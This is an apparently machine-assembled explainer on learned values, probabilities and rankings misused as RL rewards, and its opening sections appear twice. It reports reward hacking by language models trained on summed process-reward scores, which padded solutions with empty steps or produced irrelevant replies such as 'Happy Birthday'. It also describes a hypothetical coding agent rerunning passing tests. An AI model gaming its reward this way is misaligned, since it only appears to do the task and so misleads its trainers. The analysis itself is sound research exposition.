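# Learned Values, Probabilities, Confidences and Rankings Optimized as if They Were Rewards

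## What kinds of quantity can a learned score be, and what does an optimizer do with each?

A learned score is a number that a trained model outputs about a situation, an action, an answer or a person. A spam filter outputs the probability that a message is junk. A chess program estimates how good a position is for the player to move. Companies that train chatbots often use a separate model to score each draft answer, and they train that model on records of which answers people preferred.

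Learned scores usually go to an optimizer, which may be a training algorithm that adjusts a model, a planner that compares routes, or a few lines of code that sort a list and keep the top entry. Each searches for options with higher scores, in the same way whatever the scores measure.

A substitution happens when somebody uses a learned score as a different kind of quantity. The chess program's estimate, for example, is a forecast of how the game will end. If a programmer awards that estimate as points on every move, then even with a perfect forecast, a player with a winning position collects the most points by keeping the position won and delaying checkmate for as long as possible.

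The terms for describing when such things happen come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and getting numerical feedback, and from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning an agent (the program that acts) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a next state. The reward, r, is the number credited for that single step. The policy, π, is the rule or model that chooses actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return, G, is the sum of the rewards over it. Most set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that applies once for each step of delay:

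G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction might go on forever, and it favors reaching a goal sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

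The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same thing for a state and a first action: take action a now, follow the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would get there anyway, so a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Its values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which reduces a long sum to a single step:

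V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state ]

Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call this shortfall regret in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Regret is the return lost by departing from the optimal policy, which equals the negative of the optimal advantage.

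Reward and value are the two quantities people confuse most easily, since both are attached to states and both are higher when things go well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls. A state can give no reward itself and still have a high value because it leads to later rewards.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

A small example illustrates the difference. A corridor has three states, 1, 2 and 3, followed by a goal that ends the episode. In each state the agent can move forward, stay or go back (going back from state 1 leaves it in state 1). Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other transition gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

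We can compute the values by working backwards from state 3, where moving forward gives an immediate reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V(3) = 1. The best move from state 2 gives no reward and leads to state 3, so V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The best move from state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, so V(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Suppose the agent stays put in state 3 for one step and acts well afterwards. It gets a reward of 0 for that step and starts the next one in a state still worth 1, so Q(3, stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The advantage of staying is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The same calculation gives −0.09 in state 2 and −0.081 in state 1. Staying always loses a tenth of the state's value, because a one-step delay multiplies that value by 0.9.

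| State | Value | Q forward | Q stay | Q back | Advantage of staying | Advantage of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.09 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

The discount makes the Q-values differ between actions here. Murphy solves a similar corridor with a discount of 1 and finds that every action has a Q of 1, since the agent can always reach the goal eventually. Those values are correct, but the agent can't use them to choose which way to walk.

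### Utility, ranking and probability

A utility is a number whose expected value a decision-maker maximizes. If an option leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how one could measure utility. Suppose a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveler a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveler likes the lottery exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both sets of numbers describe the traveler equally well, so a utility has meaning only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant,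 much like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This also means that one person's utilities can't meaningfully be added to another's, since two travelers who answer every lottery question identically might differ enormously in how much they care.

A ranking records only the order of the options, so any numbers in that order will represent it. Some models go further and fit a Bradley–Terry score to each option, chosen so that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds of people preferring the first option to the second.

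A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is. A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match the frequencies of the events they predict, so that P(event | forecast = p) = p. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and it doesn't make them informative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but is little help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella.

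Log-odds are the same information on a scale without ends:

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

On the log-odds scale, using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, 0.99 about 4.6 and 0.999 about 6.9. The scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, which matters when an optimizer trades one case against another. Raising one forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to its log-odds and 0.009 to its probability, while raising another from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 and 0.4. Given a choice between these changes, an optimizer of total log-odds would choose the first and an optimizer of total probability the second, even though both scales rank individual forecasts in the same order.

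### Adding, picking and averaging

An optimizer can add a number up over time, pick the option with the largest number at one moment, or average the number over chance outcomes and trade it against other numbers. These operations require the number to have different properties. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed the test that still fits best. It accepts a calculation only if the result holds under every change to the scale that preserves what the scale measures.

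Picking the largest survives any change that keeps the order. A bare ranking is enough for it.

Averaging scores makes sense only if the gaps between the numbers mean something, as they do for utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only record an order, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better even though nobody's preferences had changed. Stevens tolerated breaking this rule in practice, noting that psychologists routinely average ordinal scales and often learn something, with an error that depends on how unequal the gaps are. I think the error is more serious when an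 optimizer searches for extremes, because the search can select the cases where the gaps are most misleading.

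## What kinds of quantity can a learned score be, and what does an optimizer do with each?

A learned score is a number that a trained model outputs about a situation, an action, an answer or a person. A spam filter outputs the probability that a message is junk. A chess program estimates how good a position is for the player to move. Companies that train chatbots often score each draft answer with a separate model, which they train on records of which answers people preferred.

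Learned scores usually go to an optimizer, such as a training algorithm that adjusts a model, a planner that compares routes, or a few lines of code that sort a list and keep the top entry. Each optimizer searches for options with higher scores, and it does so the same way whatever the scores measure.

A substitution happens when somebody uses a learned score as a different kind of quantity. For example, the chess program's estimate is a forecast of how the game will end. If a programmer awards that estimate as points on every move, a player with a winning position collects the most points by keeping that position for as long as possible, so checkmate becomes a mistake. This would happen even if the forecast were perfect.

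The terms used to describe when such things happen come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and getting numerical feedback, and from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning an agent (the program that acts) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a next state. The reward, r, is the number credited for that single step. The policy, π, is the rule or model that chooses actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return, G, is the sum of the rewards over it. Most set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that applies once for each step of delay:

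G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction might go on forever, and it favors reaching a goal sooner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

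The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same thing for a state and a first action: take action a now, follow the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would get there anyway, so a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Its values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which reduces a long sum to a single step:

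V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state ]

Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use "regret" for the negative of this optimal advantage, which is the return lost by departing from the optimal policy.

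Reward and value are the easiest pair to confuse, since both are assigned to states and both tend to be higher when things go well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls. A state can give no reward itself and still have a high value because it leads to rewards later.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

A small example shows the difference. A corridor has three states, 1, 2 and 3, followed by a goal that ends the episode. In each state the agent can move forward, stay or go back, though going back from state 1 leaves it in state 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

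We can work backwards from state 3, where moving forward gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V(3) = 1. From state 2, the best move gives no reward and leads to state 3, so V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. State 1 is one step further from the reward, so V(1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Suppose the agent stays in state 3 for one step and acts well afterwards. It gets 0 now and is still in a state worth 1 one step later, so Q(3, stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The advantage of staying is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The same calculation gives −0.09 in state 2 and −0.081 in state 1. The advantage of staying is always minus a tenth of the state's value, because a step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9.

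| State | Value | Q forward | Q stay | Q back | Advantage of staying | Advantage of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.09 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

The Q-values differ between actions here because of the discount. Murphy solves a similar corridor with a discount of 1 and gets a Q of 1 for every action, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. Those values are correct, but the agent can't use them to choose a direction.

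### Utility, ranking and probability

A utility is a number whose expected value a decision-maker maximizes. If an option leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure a utility. Suppose a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both sets of numbers describe the traveler equally well, so the zero point and unit of a utility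 scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. One person's utilities also can't be added to another's without further assumptions, because two travelers who answer every lottery question identically might still differ enormously in how much they care.

A ranking records only which option comes above which, so any numbers in the right order will represent it. Some models also fit a Bradley–Terry score to each option, chosen so that the difference between two options' scores gives the log-odds of people preferring the first to the second.

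A probability measures how likely an event is, from 0 to 1. A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match the frequencies of the events they predict, so that P(event | forecast = p) = p. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and even uninformative forecasts can be calibrated. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use for deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

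Log-odds carry the same information on a scale without ends:

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

Converting probabilities to log-odds preserves their order but stretches the scale near 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, 0.99 about 4.6 and 0.999 about 6.9. The stretching matters when an optimizer trades one case against another. Moving a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds and 0.009 to the probability, while moving another from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the log-odds and 0.4 to the probability. An optimizer choosing between these changes would make the first if it maximized total log-odds and the second if it maximized total probability.

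### Adding, picking and averaging

An optimizer can add a number up over time, pick the option with the largest number at one moment, or average the number over chance and trade it against other numbers. These operations require the number to have different properties. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes a test that applies well here, which is to accept only calculations whose results still hold after any change to the scale that preserves what it measures.

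Picking the largest survives any change that keeps the order. A bare ranking is enough for it.

Averaging scores requires more than knowing their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two gambles, one with even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other with even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only record an order, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better even though nobody's preferences had changed. Averages make sense when the gaps between numbers mean something, as they do for utilities. Stevens was fairly relaxed about breaking this rule, since psychologists routinely average ordinal scales and often learn something from it. The size of the error depends on how unequal the gaps are. The risk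 is greater for an optimizer than for a psychologist, because a search for the highest number can end up at the cases where the gaps are most misleading.

Adding scores over time also requires a fixed zero. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a bonus of 0.2 on every step, whatever it does. From state 3, finishing now gives a total of 1.2, while staying forever gives 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2. Adding a constant to a utility would make no difference, but here any bonus above 1/9 makes standing still the best policy, because episodes can differ in length and a longer one collects the bonus more often.

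*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives the same asymmetry from preferences. Four standard axioms of rational preference guarantee a utility that is fixed except for a scale and a constant. To get rewards that depend only on the latest step, the paper adds a fifth axiom about time, which says that putting the same step before two futures must shrink the utility gap between them by exactly that step's discount factor. The resulting reward is fixed except for a positive scale. Without the fifth axiom, the change in utility after each step can still serve as the reward, but it may then depend on everything that has happened so far.

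Even a score with a fixed zero can't always be added up like reward. Value has a fixed zero and the same units as reward, but each state's value already includes later rewards, so adding values counts those rewards more than once. In the corridor, the discounted sum of the three states' values, starting from state 1, is 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43. This is three times the true return of 0.81 because the single reward at the goal is counted three times.

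| Quantity | Adding over time | Picking the largest | Averaging over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Only if the action has no later effects | Yes |
| Value | No, it counts later rewards again | Yes, between states to start from | Yes |
| Q | No, for the same reason | Yes, between actions in one state | Yes |
| Optimal advantage | Yes if exact: the total is minus the return lost | Yes, between actions in one state | Yes |
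| Utility | Only under extra conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Probability | Gives an expected number of events | Gives the likeliest option, which may not be the best | Yes, and it supplies the weights |
| Log-odds | For independent pieces of evidence | Same order as probability | No |
| Ranking | No | Yes | No |

Advantages can be used to compare actions only within one state, a restriction that is easy to overlook. In the corridor, staying has an advantage of −0.081 in state 1 and −0.1 in state 3. The agent is better off in state 3 by any sensible measure, but comparing the two advantages directly would make state 1 look like the better place to stay.

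### Substitution and estimation error

Learned scores are also sometimes wrong. A network might estimate the value of state 2 as 0.97 when the true value is 0.9. The difference between a learned score and the quantity the model learned to estimate is an estimation error, and the usual ways to reduce it are more data, a better model or a wider range of examples.

A substitution can fail even without such a gap. Suppose we reward the agent in the corridor, on each step, with the exact value of the state it is in. In state 3, it can move forward, collecting 1 for the step and ending the episode, or it can stay forever, collecting 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Even if the goal still gives its own reward of 1, finishing at once brings only 2. Better estimates can't help here, because the values are already exact.

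*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a common way of learning rewards can produce a value function instead. The method asks people to choose between short stretches of behavior, and it fits a reward on the assumption that people compare only the rewards inside each stretch. Suppose people also consider where each stretch leads. If each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons together connect all the states, then with unlimited data the fitted "reward" equals the value function plus a constant. It would predict people's choices perfectly, and collecting more comparisons only brings it closer to the value function, not the true reward.

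The two faults can also combine. Knox and colleagues show that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because the best action in each state gets 0 and every other action gets less. A learned approximation may lack that property, and then the best policies can change. By contrast, using raw values as rewards fails even when the values are exact. Potential-based shaping, a related method, adds the discounted change in value to the ordinary reward and leaves the best policies unchanged.

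### What a reward does to the system that receives it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that a system trained on a misused score will come to seek that score. On this account, reward mainly updates the system by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can was presumably processing trash and cans at the time, so training strengthens its trash-handling routines. Nothing in that process automatically makes the robot care about reward itself. Turner also denies that reward is any kind of utility function. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the world.

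Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that in a system that understands the world well, a policy such as "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select it. The essay had already answered a version of this objection by analogy with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that mostly don't pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with reward. Christiano thought humans were weak evidence either way, since brains do a lot besides search for reward. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, proposed the milder claim that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, which seems to be about as much as the argument supports.

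Richard Ngo, also in the comments, argued that even if the real aim is good reasoning inside the system, improving the reward is still one of the best ways to get it, and there are very few others. Turner admitted in reply that he had little idea how to improve a reward function in that sense, because he didn't know which rewards produce which reasoning inside the agent. Both can be right, since changing the reward may change behavior a great deal even if no one can predict exactly how.

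The corridor example holds however this dispute is resolved. When values serve as rewards, waiting in state 3 scores 10 and finishing scores 1, so a training algorithm that tries both will strengthen waiting. The resulting agent may pursue the rewards, or it may only have a habit of waiting. If it never lingers in state 3 during training, it may learn neither. Claims about misused scores are about what the optimizer favors, so we need separate evidence for what the trained system ends up pursuing.

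## What happens when a value estimate is paid out as a reward at every step?

The agent in the corridor has no reason to finish when its reward is the exact value of each state, and paying it the exact Q-value of each action instead doesn't help. Moving forward from state 3 earns 1 and ends the episode, while staying earns 0.9 each time. An endless stay adds up to

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9² + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

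so the best policy is still to walk to state 3 and stop.

The agent would go straight to the goal if it used the same Q-values to pick the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding up the Q-values counts the goal's reward again on every step, even if the agent never earns it.

Even a short delay increases the return. Staying once and then finishing earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while finishing immediately earns 1, so an agent with a limit of 50 steps does best by reaching the goal on the 50th. Its success rate would be 100%, and anyone who tracked only that number would miss the problem. With a discount factor of γ, staying in state 3 has a Q of γ and staying forever earns γ/(1 − γ), which is more than finishing immediately earns whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.99, staying forever earns 99 times as much.

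### The bicycle that rode in circles

Researchers ran into a version of this problem in the 1990s, with a hand-written score instead of a learned one. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters near its starting point. On each lap, the program earned points while the bicycle faced the goal and lost none on the way back.

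*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a numerical example. The agent loses 1 point for every move and receives 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The programmer then adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward now nets +2 and a move back still loses 1, so each forward-and-back pair gains the agent 1 point. A hundred pairs match the reward at the goal, and the agent can keep making more.

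### Paying for the change in value

The usual repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced several known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for changes in that number:

added reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

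On Klassen's track, the potential rises by 3 with each state closer to the goal. A move forward still scores +2, but a move back now scores −4, so the two moves together score −2, the same as without a bonus.

The reason is that the added rewards telescope. Over the first two steps from state s₀, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and the potential of the state in the middle has dropped out. The same thing happens over any number of steps, which leaves only the first potential and a discounted last one. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, or goes on forever with bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does in between.

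We can use the corridor's values as the potential, with 0 for the goal. In state 3, the two actions of interest then give the following rewards.

| Action in state 3 | Q as the reward | Ordinary reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Stay for one step | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Stay forever | 9 | −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1 |

Finishing now wins by 1, the same margin as in the original task, where finishing earned 1 and staying earned 0.

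A bad potential doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose a faulty estimate gives state 2 a potential of 5 instead of 0.9. Stepping from state 1 to state 2 now earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0.81 = 3.69, but stepping back earns −4.27. With discounting, an endless loop between the two states totals −0.81. Walking to the goal earns the same −0.81 in shaping rewards, plus the real reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement on this point. Single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but the discounted sum is the same for every policy, so an agent gains nothing by looping.

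Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not just the best one, so shaping also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other way of adding rewards to transitions can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment than the theorem assumes.

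The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break in code. One is that the final state's potential must be zero. If an episode ends in a dead end with a positive potential, the agent earns a bonus for ending up there. A potential that depends on the action also creates a risk, since it lowers each action's Q-value by a different amount and the agent has to add it back before comparing actions. If the potential is Q itself, every shaped Q-value is zero, and without this correction the agent has no basis for choosing between actions. Behboudian and colleagues found a related flaw in a published method that learned its potential from arbitrary advice and could change the best policy. Once they corrected the flaw, the method no longer sped up learning, even when the advice was good.

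Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary bonuses, but the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scaling. The algebra predicts this difference, since doubling a potential only doubles a constant, while doubling an ordinary bonus changes what the robot should do.

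### How step scores became value estimates

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's written solution to a math problem. An outcome reward model estimates only whether the solution will reach the right answer. Step scores are appealing for training because a single score at the end of a long solution gives little information about which step went wrong.

The first large set of step labels, PRM800K, came from people who marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so many developers switched to computer-generated labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) describes the standard method, which cuts a solution off after some step and has a language model finish it eight times. The step's soft label is the fraction of the eight completions that reach the right answer,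 and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

Both labels estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer. If a right answer gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the soft label estimates the step's Q, with the completing model as the policy. The hard label estimates the same thing for a solver that gets eight tries. If one try succeeds with probability q, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸, so a step with a 20% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 about 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a scorer trained on such labels is a value model, though people still use it to judge whether the current step is correct.

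Their tests show the difference. They compared a scorer trained on 860,000 examples with sampled labels to one trained on about 264,000 examples with human labels, measuring how well each found the first wrong step in a solution. On an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, the human-labeled scorer averaged 56.5 and the sampled one 40.1. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the scores were 44.3 and 19.8. A capable model often recovers from an error and reaches the right answer, which gives the wrong step a good label. The label is then an accurate forecast of the model's success, but a mistake if it is meant to mark whether the step is correct.

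### A model that learned to add steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such a scorer to provide rewards. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems, and made their labels with eight completions and the hard rule. The model received 5 points for a correct final answer. It also received each step's score, which could be at most 1, and the training algorithm added up all these rewards.

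About six plausible steps therefore earned more reward than a correct answer. The model's solutions grew longer and broke up into many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The model's solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers," which scored 0.98 and 0.97 though they contained no mathematics. Much later, one step was just the word "ready" (0.12) and another was just "nothing" (0.13). The whole solution had a return of 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

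On MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, accuracy fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one pass through the training data. Training on right answers alone instead raised accuracy to 30.58%.

Gao and colleagues blame the scorer for failing to recognize meaningless repetition as bad. That is part of the cause, but a more accurate scorer of this type might well have made things worse. If a solution is going well, a useless step barely changes the chance that a competent solver will finish it, so the step's exact value is close to that of the step before. The scorer gave "ready" only 0.12, and an exact forecast would often be far higher. Even at 0.12, about 42 such steps would earn as much reward as a correct answer.

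Gao and colleagues also tested the incentive directly by padding a correct solution to a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. They added empty steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the final sentence, then compared each version's return with the original's. Summing the step scores gave much higher returns to the versions with empty steps or a repeated middle step. A fixed penalty per step didn't solve this. Dividing the scores by the number of steps didn't remove every incentive to pad either, since enough repetitions of the final sentence still raised the return above the original's.

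Two other changes worked better. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so only steps that score below the threshold affect the total reward. Delta uses the difference between neighboring steps' scores as the reward. The table below gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most likely next word and then when it samples at random from its predictions.

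| Training reward | Likeliest words | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, which is the clearest result, but they helped little beyond that. With both repairs, accuracy rose by less than a point over training on right answers alone, and on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, one of the larger models, it was slightly lower (76.00% against 76.42%) when the model picked its most likely words.

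### What Delta adds up to

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. If sₖ is the score after step k of a solution, ordinary shaping without a discount would give step k the improvement it brought, sₖ − sₖ₋₁. Delta gives it sₖ − sₖ₊₁, its own score minus the next one. The next-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a right answer.

If a solution's steps score 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the Delta rewards are −0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the score of the first step, because the 0.8 and 0.6 cancel out. A hundred extra steps in the middle would leave the total at 0.5, so padding no longer increases the total reward.

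The training algorithm credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. From the second step onward, that sum is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the second step's own score. In general, the sum from step k onward is sₖ, plus the reward for a right answer if the answer is right, so each step is credited with its own score exactly once. A single reward seems perverse when viewed alone, since the first step gets −0.3 for leading to a better second one.

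With the ordinary sign, the sum of rewards from step k onward would be the final score minus sₖ₋₁. Step k affects that sum only through how the solution ends, so the scores in between wouldn't affect any comparison between possible next steps. This is why true shaping can't change the best policy. Delta can change it because it pushes the model toward whichever next step scores highest. That is a legitimate use for a Q-value, but it works only as well as the scorer ranks the steps.

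### The same failure with human judgments of correctness

Summing step scores can ruin training even when the scorer did not learn from sampled labels. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a scorer trained on the human labels of PRM800K, so it estimated whether a step was correct, not whether the solution would succeed. In the paper's tests, this scorer was among the best available at finding errors. Summing its scores made the training of a 7-billion-parameter math model collapse after 25 updates, even in a version that was also rewarded for correct answers. By update 80, the model averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

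In one example, a model wrote nine steps. The first three set out a plan, and the other six tried to carry it out but contained several mistakes. The scores from the first step to the last added up to 2.54, so training made the opening more likely even though the final answer was wrong. The scores from the first faulty calculation onward added up to −1.07, so training made that part less likely. The model ended up planning and never calculating, which satisfies both pressures.

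Adding up correctness scores gives the expected number of correct steps, which isn't what a teacher wants to maximize. Gao's scores were forecasts of success, and adding those counts the same success many times. In both cases, a step that adds nothing to the solution can still earn a positive score, so the total grows with the number of steps. The agent in the corridor likewise earns reward for waiting in state 3.

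The same pattern applies to a robot whose reward on every video frame is the estimated fraction of its task completed. With enough time left, it gets more total reward by holding a shirt at 95% folded than by finishing. A coding agent rewarded after every command with its estimated chance of success has a similar reason to rerun tests that already pass. Rewarding the change in the estimate instead would remove both incentives.

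Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. A solution is then worth only as much as its worst step, and steps after the worst one get no credit or blame. Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its minimum. Training was much more stable, and a model trained without true answers averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on true answers.

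But using the minimum creates an incentive for very short answers, because every further step can lower it. Around update 270, the rewards from the scorer went up while correctness dropped sharply. The model had begun to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday," or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. This failure occurred in every run that relied on the scorer alone.

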